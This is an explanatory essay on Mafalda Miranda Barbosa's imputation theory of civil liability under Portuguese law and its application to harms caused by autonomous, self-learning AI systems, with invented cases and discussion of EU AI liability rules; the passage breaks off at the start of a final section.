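# Mafalda Miranda Barbosa on causation and imputation in harms caused by autonomous AI

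## What does Barbosa mean by replacing the causal link with an imputation link?

Civil liability is the part of private law that obliges one person to compensate another for harm. In most legal systems the victim must show, among other things, that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about what "caused" should mean.

Mafalda Miranda Barbosa is a professor of civil law at the University of Coimbra. Since her doctoral thesis, *Do nexo de causalidade ao nexo de imputação* (2013), she has argued that courts should ask whether the harm belongs to the defendant's sphere of responsibility, instead of looking for a cause-and-effect link between conduct and harm. If it does, there is what she calls an imputation link (*nexo de imputação*). One practical reason she gave was that courts and scholars disagreed so deeply about causation that a great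 many claims for damages failed on that point alone. She has since applied the theory to artificial intelligence, and writes in *IA, riscos e responsabilidade* (2024) that it is needed more urgently there. But the theory is general, and it is easiest to understand through ordinary accidents.

### What a victim has to show in Portugal

Under article 483 of the Portuguese Civil Code of 1966, which sets out fault liability, a victim who has no contract with the defendant normally needs an unlawful act, fault, damage and a causal link. In the central case, an act is unlawful because its result violates an absolute right, meaning one that holds against everyone, such as the right to life, bodily integrity or property. Breaching a statute that protects other people's interests can also be unlawful. The Code gives no general protection to wealth as such, so a person who has only lost money will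 often have no claim. Fault means, roughly, that an average person in the defendant's place would have foreseen the injury and should have acted differently. Under strict liability, a person is liable without fault for harm from a risk that the law assigns to them.

Article 563, headed "causal link", limits compensation to damage that the victim would probably not have suffered without the injury. Article 570 covers cases in which victims contributed to their own harm.

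### The usual causal tests

Under the but-for test (*conditio sine qua non*), conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The German jurist Maximilian von Buri built the test on John Stuart Mill's idea that a cause is the whole set of conditions that together invariably produce an effect. The test treats each necessary condition as a cause.

Barbosa criticises this test on several grounds in her chapter of Barbosa and Muniz (2017), *Responsabilidade Civil*, a volume marking fifty years of the Portuguese Code. A judge who applies it has to imagine what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly, and can only do so from experience of what usually happens. The result therefore seems certain but rests on a guess about probabilities. The test also makes too many people liable, since any accident has countless necessary conditions. In other cases it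 makes too few people liable. If two people each do enough to bring about the same harm, each can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway. The test also works poorly when the harm comes about through the victim's own decision, as when someone acts on bad advice. Her underlying objection is philosophical: law deals with what ought to be, and a description of how events followed one another cannot settle who ought to answer for them.

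Adequate causation was meant to fix some of these defects. Johannes von Kries, who gave it its early form, asked whether conduct of a certain type appreciably raises the chance of harm of a certain type. Most Portuguese scholars and courts think that article 563 adopts this test. The drafting history supports this reading, since the wording follows a proposal by Francisco Pereira Coelho, who favoured the test. António Menezes Cordeiro disagrees because he thinks it would make no sense for a legislature to prescribe a theory. He reads the article as merely relieving the victim of proving every step in the chain of events.

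Barbosa's best argument against the adequacy test is that the result depends on how the judge describes the case, and the test has no rule for choosing a description. A light blow to the face does not normally kill a person, but it may well do so if the person is a severe haemophiliac. Choosing whose point of view to adopt raises a similar difficulty. If the judge takes into account what the attacker knew about the victim's illness, the inquiry becomes one about fault. If the judge ignores the attacker's knowledge and looks back with full information, only a statistic remains. Barbosa sides here with Menezes Cordeiro and Luís Menezes Leitão, who regard adequacy as an empty formula.

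Menezes Leitão himself looks to the protective purpose of the rule, meaning the harms that the rule imposing liability exists to prevent. In *Haftungsbegründende Kausalität e haftungsausfüllende Kausalität* (2017), Barbosa judges this test a failure, along with the other two. Yet she asks in her own model whether the injury was among those that the breached duty should have prevented. She is closer to this school than her verdict suggests, and one German case shows where they differ.

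### The man who had to retire

On 7 June 1968 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a case in which a driver had caused a crash and another man had hurt his head. Doctors examined the man and found cerebral sclerosis, a disease that had nothing to do with the crash but forced him into early retirement. He sued the driver for his lost income.

The claimant met the but-for test, since he would have gone on working without the crash. He also met the adequacy test, because the court thought it well within common experience for a head injury to lead to an examination, and for the examination to reveal a latent disease early. But the court dismissed the claim, reasoning that the ban on injuring people does not exist to keep their illnesses undiscovered, and that a disease that ends a career is a general risk of life.

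Barbosa agrees that the driver should not pay, but she rejects the reasoning because of how she divides the causal link.

### Founding and filling

Portuguese lawyers traditionally worked with a single link between the defendant's conduct and the damage, while German lawyers use two. Liability-founding causation links the conduct to the violation of a right, and liability-filling causation links that violation to the losses that follow. Barbosa thinks that article 483 makes this division unavoidable. If unlawfulness lies in the result, a court cannot say that the defendant did anything unlawful until it has attributed the result to the defendant, because a death caused by natural forces is not a wrong committed by anyone.

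Barbosa, however, draws the line between founding and filling questions differently from some German commentators, who separate the initial injury from later ones. Suppose A knocks B down, breaking B's leg, and the ambulance taking B to hospital then crashes, breaking B's collarbone. For those commentators, the broken leg is a founding question and the broken collarbone a filling one. For Barbosa, both are founding questions, whichever came first, because both injuries violate B's bodily integrity. Filling covers only losses that are not themselves violations of an absolute right, such as lost wages or the cost of repairs.

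The wording of article 563 connects "the injury" with the damage, and Barbosa takes it to govern only the filling link. Paulo Mota Pinto, another Coimbra civil lawyer, had already read it that way, treating the founding link as something that article 483 presupposes. If article 563 does not govern the founding link, the majority loses its main textual support for adequate causation at the stage where Barbosa most wants to replace that theory.

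For liability-filling causation, the link between the violated right and the resulting losses, Barbosa proposes a test based on the content of that right. She pictures two circles, one containing the uses a right makes available to anyone who holds it and the other containing what this particular owner meant to do with it. A loss counts if it falls within the uses the right secures. If someone wrecks a van, the owner can claim for deliveries the van would have made, and the court need not ask whether that loss was a probable result of the defendant's conduct.

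The test is less neutral than it sounds, because the judge must still make a moral judgment about what the right includes. In 1976 the Bundesgerichtshof heard the claim of a sex worker who had been unable to work for thirty days after an accident. It refused to award her usual earnings because it considered the work contrary to good morals, and awarded only enough to cover basic needs. Five years later, an Austrian court allowed a similar claim in full. Barbosa would settle the matter at the filling stage. She argues that bodily integrity includes the capacity to work but not a freedom to exploit one's body sexually, so these earnings fall outside the right. Anyone who takes the Austrian court's view will define the right more broadly using the same test.

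In their comment on the 1968 case, Reinhard Zimmermann and Jens Kleinschmidt saw the man's retirement as a consequential loss to which the court had rightly applied a stricter filter. Barbosa treats the disease as an injury to health and asks whether it can be traced to the driver's sphere of responsibility. She compares that sphere with the general risks of life and concludes that it cannot. This is tidy but a little strained, because the man never alleged that the crash had given him sclerosis. He had lost his salary, which on her own definitions looks like a matter for filling.

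### How the founding judgment works

Barbosa's theory centers on the judgment that attributes to a person the violation of a right. In an example that is not hers, a builder digs a trench across a footpath and leaves it overnight with no light or barrier. A pedestrian falls in and breaks her leg.

Barbosa starts from the idea that the builder is a free person. She argues that people develop only through their dealings with one another and that each can demand respect from the rest, so freedom to act brings duties. These include duties of care (*deveres no tráfego*), which require people to protect others from dangers arising from their own activities. The builder owes these duties before anyone comes down the path. This is role responsibility, which means he is responsible *for* other people.

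By leaving the trench open, he breaches the duty and becomes responsible *to* the people he has endangered, within a wider sphere of risk and responsibility. In principle, he must answer for every injury rooted in that sphere. The breach helps to show fault and also sets the range of injuries that the court may attribute to him. It is enough that he could have known he was creating a zone of danger; he need not have foreseen the pedestrian's particular injury, such as a broken leg. For some people, the limits of the sphere are clear in advance because they have a special role or belong to a defined group exposed to a common danger. For everyone else, the court must find that the defendant increased the risk, which the breach of duty can prove.

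Several things defeat imputation at this point:

- The harm was impossible, because there was nothing to injure or because the means could not have injured it.
- The defendant created no risk, or reduced one. A workman who shoves a pedestrian out of the path of a falling beam does not answer for the bruise.
- The injury came from chance or force majeure, meaning an event beyond the defendant's control. Even then, he may have had a duty to limit its effects.
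- The same injury would have happened if the defendant had behaved lawfully. The builder can try to show that the pedestrian would have fallen just as badly with a light and a barrier in place.

If none of these applies, and complying with the duty should have prevented the injury, the court compares the builder's sphere with others.

It looks first at the general risks of life. Suppose the trench sends the pedestrian down another street, where lightning strikes her. The builder only put her in that place at that moment. Barbosa asks whether events of this type are spread more or less evenly over that time and place, so that everyone is exposed to them. If they are, the builder is not liable. The question is useful, but it raises the same problem she found in adequate causation, since the answer can depend on how the judge describes the "type" of event. A judge who describes it as a lightning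 strike on the open hillside to which the diversion led, rather than simply as a lightning strike, may not consider it a risk that everyone runs.

Barbosa next considers the victim's own sphere. If the builder did not know that the pedestrian had brittle bones, he is still liable for the worse fracture, because someone who breaches a duty takes the risk of meeting a fragile victim. Barbosa makes an exception for frailties so rare and severe that the victim ought to have taken special precautions. If the builder did know, he is normally liable, unless it would be unreasonable to treat that knowledge as making him the victim's guarantor. If the victim acted freely, for example by jumping the trench for a bet, the court asks whether the builder's duty was meant to prevent such behaviour and how serious each side's conduct was. One sphere may absorb the other, or the two may coexist.

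Barbosa divides the analysis under Article 570 as she divides causation. If the victim's conduct made the injury itself worse, the comparison of spheres applies. If the victim let the financial losses mount up after the injury, Barbosa looks to principles such as good faith to determine whether the victim had a duty to limit them.

The hardest case is when a third party intervenes, for example by pushing the pedestrian into the trench. If the third party did not act freely, because the builder induced the act or left no reasonable alternative, the builder remains liable. If the third party acted freely, the builder is still liable when the immediate purpose of his duty was to prevent such behaviour. Otherwise, the court must weigh how deliberate the intervention was against the level of risk the builder had created.

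### What becomes of proof and the but-for test

Barbosa claims two advantages for this model. It lightens the victim's burden of proof, and it makes the but-for test unnecessary, because a court discards irrelevant conduct when it draws the sphere.

The imputation link makes the pedestrian's case easier to prove. She has to establish the breach and show that the danger it created could have caused her injury, which is enough to bring the injury within the sphere of risk. A builder who says the injury would have happened anyway must then prove either what actually caused it or that lawful conduct would almost certainly have made no difference. Barbosa justifies this by arguing that whoever takes on a sphere of risk also takes on the risk of litigation.

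The other claim is harder to accept as she puts it. When the builder argues that a light and a barrier would have changed nothing, the court has to imagine what would have happened if he had behaved properly, as the but-for test requires. Barbosa instead describes this defence as showing that the builder's breach did not increase the risk, so the act was never unlawful. But the judge still faces the same hypothetical question. Her account changes who raises it and who loses when nobody can answer it. That change may decide the outcome when evidence is poor, and it is probably the theory's most important practical feature.

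Barbosa has expanded the model since her 2013 thesis but kept its basic approach. The thesis concentrated on founding causation and the violation of rights, with some closing remarks on filling causation. Her 2025 book, *Causalidade fundamentadora e causalidade preenchedora da responsabilidade civil*, gives filling causation a chapter, interprets article 563 there, and adds an excursus on contract. The book keeps the three comparisons of spheres and the claims about proof and the but-for test. Its grounds for excluding imputation include a long section on necessity, where a person does harm to avert a danger, which the 2017 article did not list.

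### Critics and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the split between founding and filling. Some scholars see only a difference of viewpoint, in which a lawyer who looks at the wrongdoer asks about the injury and one who looks at the victim asks about the losses. Zimmermann and Kleinschmidt give the example of a man who destroys his neighbour's fence, after which the neighbour's cows escape. The but-for test governs both the damage to the fence and the loss of the cows, so the split seems to make no difference. Barbosa answers that the example wrongly draws the line between earlier and later harm. In her version, the line depends on whether the later harm itself violates a right.

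In Portugal, Pedro de Albuquerque has criticised the distinction, while Mota Pinto defends it with reservations. Mota Pinto concedes that it is hard to formulate precisely and that nothing in the nature of things requires it, but he would keep it because it separates who is liable from how much they owe and allows the losses to be proved less strictly. Jorge Sinde Monteiro raised a narrower doubt in 1989 when discussing breaches of protective statutes. He thought that where the initial injury already presupposes fault, a further test of adequacy only repeats the inquiry. Barbosa replies that a person can be at fault without the injury being attributable to them, so fault alone cannot determine which injuries are attributable.

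Barbosa's filling test depends on an idea of damage that Pereira Coelho had objected to long before her thesis. He argued that if someone destroys a thing I own but have forgotten about, I have suffered damage because my wealth has shrunk, even though none of my plans has failed. Barbosa admits that the point troubled her. She answers that owners who sue have by then learned of the loss, and that even an owner with no use for a thing keeps an interest in being able to sell it. In such a case her two circles coincide and the owner recovers the market value. This meets the objection, though it brings her close to Pereira Coelho's own measure.

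The idea of imputation has a precedent in Portuguese law. Manuel Gomes da Silva wrote in 1944 that causation was only one aspect of imputing damage to a person, and that a fact counts as a cause when it produces harm in the way the law envisaged. Most scholars and courts nevertheless kept to adequate causation. In Brazil, Eduardo Nunes de Souza (2018), in *Nexo causal e culpa na responsabilidade civil*, rejects replacing causation with an imputation link. He argues that judges must respect the legal requirements, and that departures from them have largely served to let judges decide by their own sense of fairness.

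Barbosa's model gives a judge far more guidance than an appeal to fairness alone would. It gives the most guidance where the purpose of a duty is clear, and the least where a third party has acted freely in a way the duty was not designed to address. Two judges who accept her theory could agree on every fact about the push into the trench and still disagree about whether the builder must pay.

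## Why do self-learning systems make it hard to find someone answerable?

The builder who left a trench open could easily have known what might happen to people walking past at night. Someone who puts a self-learning system to work may not have that knowledge, because part of the system's behaviour comes from data it processes after leaving its developer. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the resulting problem the responsibility gap. In outline, the argument is:

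1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and had enough control to prevent the harm.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that nobody wrote and that its makers and users cannot reliably predict.
3. For some harms, therefore, no maker or user meets the conditions of responsibility.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

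Barbosa has described the same problem as Matthias, though she does not use his phrase in *IA, riscos e responsabilidade*. In *Direitos da pessoa "digital" ou direitos na época digital?* (2024), a lecture to the Lisbon Academy of Sciences, she says that once computers learn from their surroundings, it is hard to trace responsibility back to a programmer who can no longer control the system or predict its results. She cites Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who wrote about killer robots in 2007. She insists that there is still a human being behind the software, but she worries that a claim against that person often fails to meet the ordinary requirements.

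### What each feature does to a claim

AI systems work over networks, so a connection can fail and outsiders can break in. Barbosa takes two examples from a 2020 European Commission report. Iceland had warned other countries about a children's smartwatch whose location system could give strangers a way to reach the child. Germany had reported a car whose radio software had security flaws that could give outsiders access to the vehicle's controls. If an intruder used such a flaw to cause a crash, the victim would have trouble establishing the causal link (for Barbosa, the imputation link) between the manufacturer and the injury, because an unknown person's act would have intervened.

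Autonomy and self-learning make it harder to establish both fault and the link between someone's conduct and the harm. A system that can go beyond its original programming may work very differently after a year of use. Barbosa adds that it processes signs without understanding their meaning, which makes it prone to distortions. Yet a user who switched it on and followed the instructions was not obviously careless.

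Because a self-learning system depends on data, part of its safety is outside the control of both programmer and user. Inaccurate data can distort the results of sound software, and another AI system may have corrupted that data. Businesses and users also add applications and make their own changes. Barbosa therefore calls the system an ecosystem, in which it is usually impossible to identify the true cause of a harm. This also affects unlawfulness, which in her view depends on attributing the injury to someone.

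Opacity makes all of these elements harder to prove. Drawing on Jenna Burrell's work on machine-learning algorithms, Barbosa distinguishes three kinds:

- Corporate opacity is deliberate: companies keep their algorithms secret to protect their business.
- Cognitive opacity comes from the public's inability to understand how an algorithm works or the language it uses.
- Technical opacity comes with deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on data. Even the programmers cannot set out the path by which the software reached a decision.

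Each kind of opacity calls for a different remedy. A court can order a company to open its files, and an expert can explain code to a judge, but neither step helps much if the programmers cannot reconstruct the decision. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to supply clear instructions. Barbosa points out that these duties address only cognitive opacity. They leave trade secrets protected and cannot remove the opacity built into deep learning. A patient may know that an AI system misread her scan and still be unable to show why.

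### Harm without fault

In *Autonomous Systems and Tort Law* (2024), Barbosa says fault is sometimes easy to find, for example when a robot's owner fails to update its software or protect it from hackers. But she thinks that in many other situations damage arises without any fault.

Suppose a care home buys a robot that delivers residents' meals and learns from its own delivery records. The developer tests it thoroughly, and the home installs every update and follows the instructions. Over several months the robot records some deliveries wrongly, learns a faster route from the bad records, and knocks a resident down in a corridor it had never used. If an average careful person in the developer's or the home's position would not have foreseen this, neither is at fault under Portuguese law.

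The example is invented, but Barbosa has this type of case in mind when she criticises the European rules for having no strict liability for AI. She says they leave "in the shadow" harm that follows when an algorithm corrupts its own data. She thinks the rules were written on the assumption that someone can control the risk, but that many forms of autonomous operation are already uncontrollable and more will become so.

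Barbosa's own theory narrows the gap somewhat. Matthias's argument makes responsibility depend on foreseeing what the machine will do, while Barbosa asks only whether the defendant could have known they were creating a zone of danger. A developer who puts a heavy robot among frail people could certainly have known that. But where liability rests on fault, she also requires a breach of duty, and nobody in the care home breached one.

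### Making the machine liable

If no human is answerable for harm a robot causes, the law could try to hold the robot itself answerable. Divino (2021), in *Inteligência Artificial como sujeito de direito*, dates the growth of this debate among lawyers from Lawrence Solum's 1992 essay on legal personhood for artificial intelligences. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, possibly with "electronic personality" where they made autonomous decisions. AI and robotics experts objected in an open letter.

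In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position. It now thought legal personality unnecessary, because harm involving AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Barbosa welcomed this change, which Daria Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, records in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (2023).

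Barbosa sets out the case for electronic personality at length before rejecting it. Electronic personality would give victims someone to sue even when no human was at fault. It also has some theoretical support. If human dignity rests on reason, and reasoning is only information processing, then a machine could qualify, perhaps ahead of a baby or a person in a coma. Some neuroscientists hold that unconscious brain processes settle our decisions before we are aware of them, which would make us no freer than a programmed machine. And nineteenth-century German jurists came to treat legal personality as a bare capacity to hold rights and duties, which a legislature could give to anything it chose.

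Gunther Teubner, a German private-law scholar, defends a more modest version. He identifies separate risks in software acting on its own, in people and machines acting together, and in many systems interacting. He proposes limited legal personality for some software, recognition of human–machine associations, and a pool to cover some risks. Software with this status could make contracts on someone's behalf. Critics say the status would shield people from liability, and Teubner replies that the law already allows this with limited companies.

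Barbosa starts her answer with what makes someone a person. She argues that dignity belongs to beings who live in relation to others, recognise them as equals and owe them care, regardless of how well they calculate. She takes this idea from Christian theology, especially Joseph Ratzinger, and from the Coimbra legal philosopher António Castanheira Neves, though she thinks people in Western culture have inherited it even if they do not share the faith. On this view, the law recognises the personality of human beings, whatever their condition, rather than granting it, and a machine has no such claim to personality however much computing power it has.

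Barbosa also thinks freedom involves more than choosing between options. A free person can take other people's interests into account and rise above their own circumstances. A self-driving car can choose a route unaided, but it does not set its own rules. She answers the neuroscientists with the philosopher Joaquim Braga's criticism of a 1983 experiment by Benjamin Libet, who detected brain activity before his subjects reported deciding to make a simple movement. Braga objects that the subjects did not have to choose between different actions, and that a person can decide to move and then put it off.

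Barbosa argues that a machine processes language without access to its meaning, so its compliance with a programmed rule is not ethical conduct that the law can judge. This argument is the part of her case most open to challenge, because philosophers disagree about what understanding requires and the systems keep changing, but the rest of her answer does not depend on it.

Companies have legal personality even though they lack dignity and freedom. Barbosa argues that the law gives it to them so that people can pursue shared purposes. The only human interest she sees in making an algorithm liable is the operator's interest in avoiding liability. She thinks Teubner's comparison of algorithms with companies fails because limited liability in companies is about debts. When someone commits a wrong while acting for a company, the victim can still sue that person, and the company serves as an extra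 guarantee. Unlike an algorithm, a company also has its own assets. According to Barbosa, Teubner accepts that personality would make sense only if algorithms had resources and could pursue their own profit.

This last reply should persuade even readers who reject her philosophy. A legislature could require every robot to have its own capital, but the developer or owner would have to provide the money, and the law could simply make them liable instead.

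### Compensation funds

A compensation fund would pay victims without anyone having to determine who was answerable. In its 2017 resolution, the Parliament suggested that liability might be limited for manufacturers, owners and users who contributed to one. *Autonomous Systems and Tort Law* treats a fund, direct liability of the system and a new form of strict liability as separate solutions, but in her book *Inteligência Artificial*, Barbosa discusses funds under the heading of liability of AI entities. Funds and such liability belong together, since a robot without property could pay only out of money that other people had set aside.

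Barbosa approves of compulsory insurance, at least in the form the Parliament proposed in 2020. That proposal, which never became law, combined insurance with rules assigning the risk to an operator. The insurer would pay, but a court would still decide whose risk it was. By her standards, a fund alone does less, because she grounds law in the person as a being who answers to others, and a fund compensates the victim without holding anyone answerable. It could still help when the liable person has neither insurance nor money.

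### Has control disappeared or spread out?

Kim disputes the claim behind the gap, that nobody can predict or control what these systems do. She argues that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" make software sound like an agent and hide the people who made it. If a self-driving car leaves the road, it has applied a fixed computation to its current input, using parameters that came from the choice of model, the training data and the learning algorithm. Given the same input and conditions, it would do the same again. Kim therefore prefers to call such harm "AI-mediated". In her view, human control remains but is dispersed among many people.

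She compares such a harm to a brick falling on a passer-by. Gravity, a flaw in the building, the pedestrian's choice of route and someone's decision to drop the brick may all play a part, and courts have long dealt with cases of multiple or uncertain causes. Kim wants lawyers to examine those methods before they reinvent tort law. She thinks that when a model gradually loses accuracy, investigators can often narrow the explanation to a few decisive factors if developers have documented the system's training and operation and give access to the records.

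Kim sees practical dangers in describing AI as autonomous. Lawmakers may underestimate how much harm people can prevent, and judges may fail to connect an output with human conduct. Users may also misjudge the danger, and she cites research suggesting that people trust an autonomous vehicle more when it has human-like features.

Barbosa and Kim disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Like Kim, Barbosa says that AI is always deterministic, that its autonomy is merely technological, and that a human being stands behind it. But she adds that a system which learns is both deterministic and unpredictable, and Kim does not fully answer this point. Fault depends on what a careful person would have foreseen, and causes can strictly determine an outcome that no one could have foreseen.

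Kim's 2023 account of the technology is also out of date. She observed that most applications were built for specific tasks, which fits a program for classifying cells better than the general-purpose agents now in use. She wrote that a machine-learning system cannot violate its instructions, and gave the mathematical function used to train it as an example. A system cannot set that function aside, but it may still do something its operator has forbidden.

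Suppose a hacker had caused a crash through the radio of the car that Germany reported, and then vanished. Kim and Barbosa would both find a human duty-holder. Kim would look for the human decisions that left the software insecure. Barbosa would ask whether the manufacturer had breached a duty meant to keep intruders out. If it had, she would impute the injury to the manufacturer, even though the hacker acted freely.

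Kim and Barbosa might disagree about the care home. Kim recommends building monitoring into systems that keep learning, so she would probably ask whether the developer should have noticed the bad records. If so, the developer was at fault, and the gap was smaller than it looked. If courts make the duty to monitor so demanding that no careful developer could meet it, they will be imposing strict liability while calling it fault. With a less demanding duty, some residents will have no claim based on fault. Kim does not take sides between fault and strict liability, whereas Barbosa thinks strict liability is justified here. Kim's approach also needs records that show which human decision mattered, and these may not exist because of technical opacity.

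## How can a harm be imputed when nobody can trace what the system did?

In an invented case, a private company sends out ambulances for a city, and an AI system decides which call gets the next one. The system's instructions say that operators must ask callers about breathing, speech and consciousness, and enter the answers. To shorten its calls, the company drops these questions and feeds the system each patient's old medical records instead. A woman calls because her husband, who is having a stroke, cannot speak properly. The system puts the call near the bottom of the queue, the ambulance takes fifty minutes, and he never regains the use of his right arm.

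Nobody can explain why the system ranked the call so low, and nobody can rerun it with the correct answers because no operator asked the questions.

Under the but-for test, the patient must show that he would have kept the use of his arm if the company had supplied suitable data. With that data, the system might have ranked the call higher, or it might have made the same mistake. He cannot prove which, so he loses, even though the evidence is missing because the company took a shortcut.

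### What the AI Act adds to a fault claim

Barbosa starts with the duties the company owed people before any harm occurred. In her view, the duties in the EU AI Act define the role responsibility of each person involved with a system. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on data of adequate quality, make it log events automatically and design it so that people can supervise it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent supervisors, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, takes on the provider's duties.

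Systems that set priorities for emergency services are high-risk. Most importantly for the ambulance company, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires a deployer who controls the input data to ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

Barbosa suggests that many of these duties are duties of care towards others, unless they are owed to public authorities. She also asks whether some provisions of the Act count as statutes that protect other people's interests. If they do, even someone who has lost only money could have a claim.

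Barbosa (2020), in *Robots advisors e responsabilidade civil*, had already applied this reasoning to automated investment advice. The Portuguese Securities Code protects investors, and the EU's securities regulator had recommended that firms test and monitor their advisory algorithms. She used the recommendations to fill in the details of the firms' legal duties, which made it easier to blame a firm and to impute a client's loss to it.

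She does not settle which provisions of the AI Act protect individuals in this sense. She thinks EU lawmakers mainly wanted to improve the market by raising trust in AI, which might count against her reading. But in 2022 the European Commission described the Act's requirements as a way to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. The duty to use suitable data fits that description well.

Once the company breaches such a duty, the court can presume that it was at fault. Its role responsibility also becomes liability, which in principle covers every injury that compliance could have avoided. The judge identifies these injuries by asking what the duty exists to prevent. Barbosa insists that this is a normative judgment, not an estimate of probability.

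A dispatch system needs suitable data to avoid misjudging how urgently people need help. The stroke patient's ambulance came late because of such a misjudgment, which better data could have prevented. The injury therefore falls within the company's sphere of responsibility, and the patient can win without anyone having to explain the ranking. The company can still avoid liability by proving that the system would have ranked the call just as low with the correct answers, or that the stroke had done its damage before any ambulance could have arrived. It loses if neither can be established.

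The purpose of the duty also limits the claim. If the company had used suitable data but failed to send a form to a regulator, that breach would not support the patient's claim, because the duty to send the form is not meant to prevent late ambulances.

Barbosa is uneasy about the Act's presumption that a system meeting recognised technical standards also meets the corresponding legal requirements. She asks whether a victim can rebut this presumption, but does not answer. If victims cannot rebut it, a provider who followed the standards will not be in breach of those requirements, and the committees that write the standards will in effect decide how far the provider's responsibility extends. The ambulance company could not rely on this presumption, because its breach lay in how it used the system.

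### When a statute assigns the risk

Suppose the operators asked every question and entered the answers correctly, but the system still ranked the call too low because of a pattern it had learned from earlier calls. If the company took every reasonable precaution, the fault claim fails, as it did in the care home.

Article 493 of the Portuguese Civil Code presumes fault in those who must watch over certain things or who carry out dangerous activities. In her 2020 article, Barbosa thought that this presumption could apply to AI, but that a defendant could rebut it when harm came from the system's normal autonomous operation despite every precaution. The claim would then fail, which is one reason she wants strict liability.

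Under strict liability, the legislature defines the sphere of risk in advance, and a person is responsible for it regardless of how they act in the particular case. Someone who programs or uses an algorithm covered by the rule is responsible in principle for every injury the algorithm could cause. Barbosa again speaks of possibility rather than probability. The judge narrows the range by asking whether the injury is an instance of the risk that led the legislature to make the rule.

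Suppose Portugal made companies strictly liable for AI dispatch systems because such systems can misjudge urgency without any human error. The stroke patient's injury falls within that risk. But if a correctly dispatched ambulance hits a cyclist on the way, the cyclist's injury falls outside that risk, even though the collision would not have happened without the dispatch. The cyclist would have to rely on the rules about traffic accidents.

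The answer depends on how broadly the legislature understood the risk. In discussing the European Parliament's 2020 proposal, Barbosa lists autonomous action, outside interference and the need for a network connection among the risks common to all AI systems. If the Portuguese rule covered all of these, the company would also have to pay when a hacker reordered the queue. A rule limited to the system's own errors would not cover that harm. If the drafters never considered the point, a judge may have little guidance.

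### The presumption in the proposed AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help victims with the same problem of proof. It dealt only with fault claims outside contract, and it kept the language of causation. Under article 4, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, on three conditions:

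- The claimant had proved, or the court had presumed, that the defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

A claimant could meet the condition about breach by proving that the user of a high-risk system had fed it irrelevant data, as the ambulance company did. The company could try to rebut the presumption. It could also stop the court from applying the presumption by showing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link himself. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only where the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

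The proposal did not cover harm that followed from a person's own assessment of AI advice. If a human dispatcher had considered the ranking and then chosen the order herself, the patient would have had to rely on the ordinary rules. The Commission thought proving causation was no harder in such cases than in cases without AI.

Barbosa objects that it is unclear what the court is supposed to presume if the claimant has already shown that the output caused the damage. The wording of article 4 answers this, because the claimant proves the link between output and damage, while the court presumes only the link between fault and output, the one step that takes place inside the machine. In the ambulance case, the court would presume that the old medical records led to the low ranking. The patient would still need dispatch times to show that the ranking delayed the ambulance, and doctors to show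 that earlier treatment would have saved the use of his arm.

She also objects that article 4 confuses the scope of the breached duty with probability and with the difficulty of proof. The Commission's explanations lend this some support. Under recital 22, failing to file documents with an authority would not trigger the presumption in a claim for physical injury, because that duty is not directly intended to prevent such injury. Recital 25 gives almost the same example but a different reason, that the failure is unlikely to have influenced the output. The drafters do not seem to have been clear about which condition ruled out the presumption.

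Even so, the likelihood condition can change the result. Suppose the breach might have affected the ranking but probably did not. The patient then gets no presumption under article 4. Barbosa's method is more generous to victims in this case, because it keeps the injury within the company's sphere until the company proves its defence. She also takes defendants' ability to rebut the presumption as a sign that reasoning from probability is fragile. This criticism is unconvincing, since defendants can escape imputation under her theory too.

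Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) made a different criticism of the proposal in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*. They thought its presumptions and disclosure rules did too little for victims when large language models behave unpredictably and people hand complex tasks to autonomous agents. They suggested that these risks could justify moving EU law towards strict liability.

The proposed AI liability directive never became law. According to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*, the committee on the internal market considered it premature and unnecessary. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes its reason as "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and made it official on 6 October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*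 (2025). Barbosa's article on AI and causation, accepted in October 2024, treats the proposal as pending.

### Does "could have been avoided" bring back the but-for test?

As with the unlit trench, the judge must still imagine a defendant who complied. But Barbosa asks whether compliance *could* have prevented the injury, rather than whether it *would* have, which is the but-for test.

Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose tests on other stroke calls show that the dispatch system ranks 80 calls out of 100 too low even with the correct answers, and all 100 too low with old medical records. Suppose too that every patient whose call it ranks too low suffers lasting harm. The company's shortcut then harms 20 patients in every 100, but nobody can tell which 20.

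If each patient has to prove the but-for link, all 100 will probably lose, including the 20 whom the company harmed. Under Barbosa's test, the company pays all 100, including the 80 who would have suffered the same harm anyway. This is because suitable data could have helped any of them, and the company cannot show in any one case that it would almost certainly have made no difference. A court could instead award each patient a fifth of their loss, which would match the total harm the company did. But the court would need probability to work out that share, and Barbosa keeps probability out of the judgment.

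Her test therefore differs from the but-for test, but it can make a defendant pay for much more harm than the defendant caused. This is easier to justify when the breach itself destroyed the evidence, as in the ambulance case, than when the evidence is missing only because of how the technology works.

The theory also still depends on probability in extreme cases. If suitable data would have helped only one patient in a thousand, compliance still *could* have avoided any one of the injuries. The company's best answer would be that compliance would almost certainly have made no difference. To accept that answer, the judge has to decide how small the chance of avoiding the injury must be before it can be disregarded.

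### Was the system involved at all?

Suppose instead that the dispatch software kept failing that evening, and the operators sometimes set the order by hand. Nobody knows whether the system ranked the patient's call.

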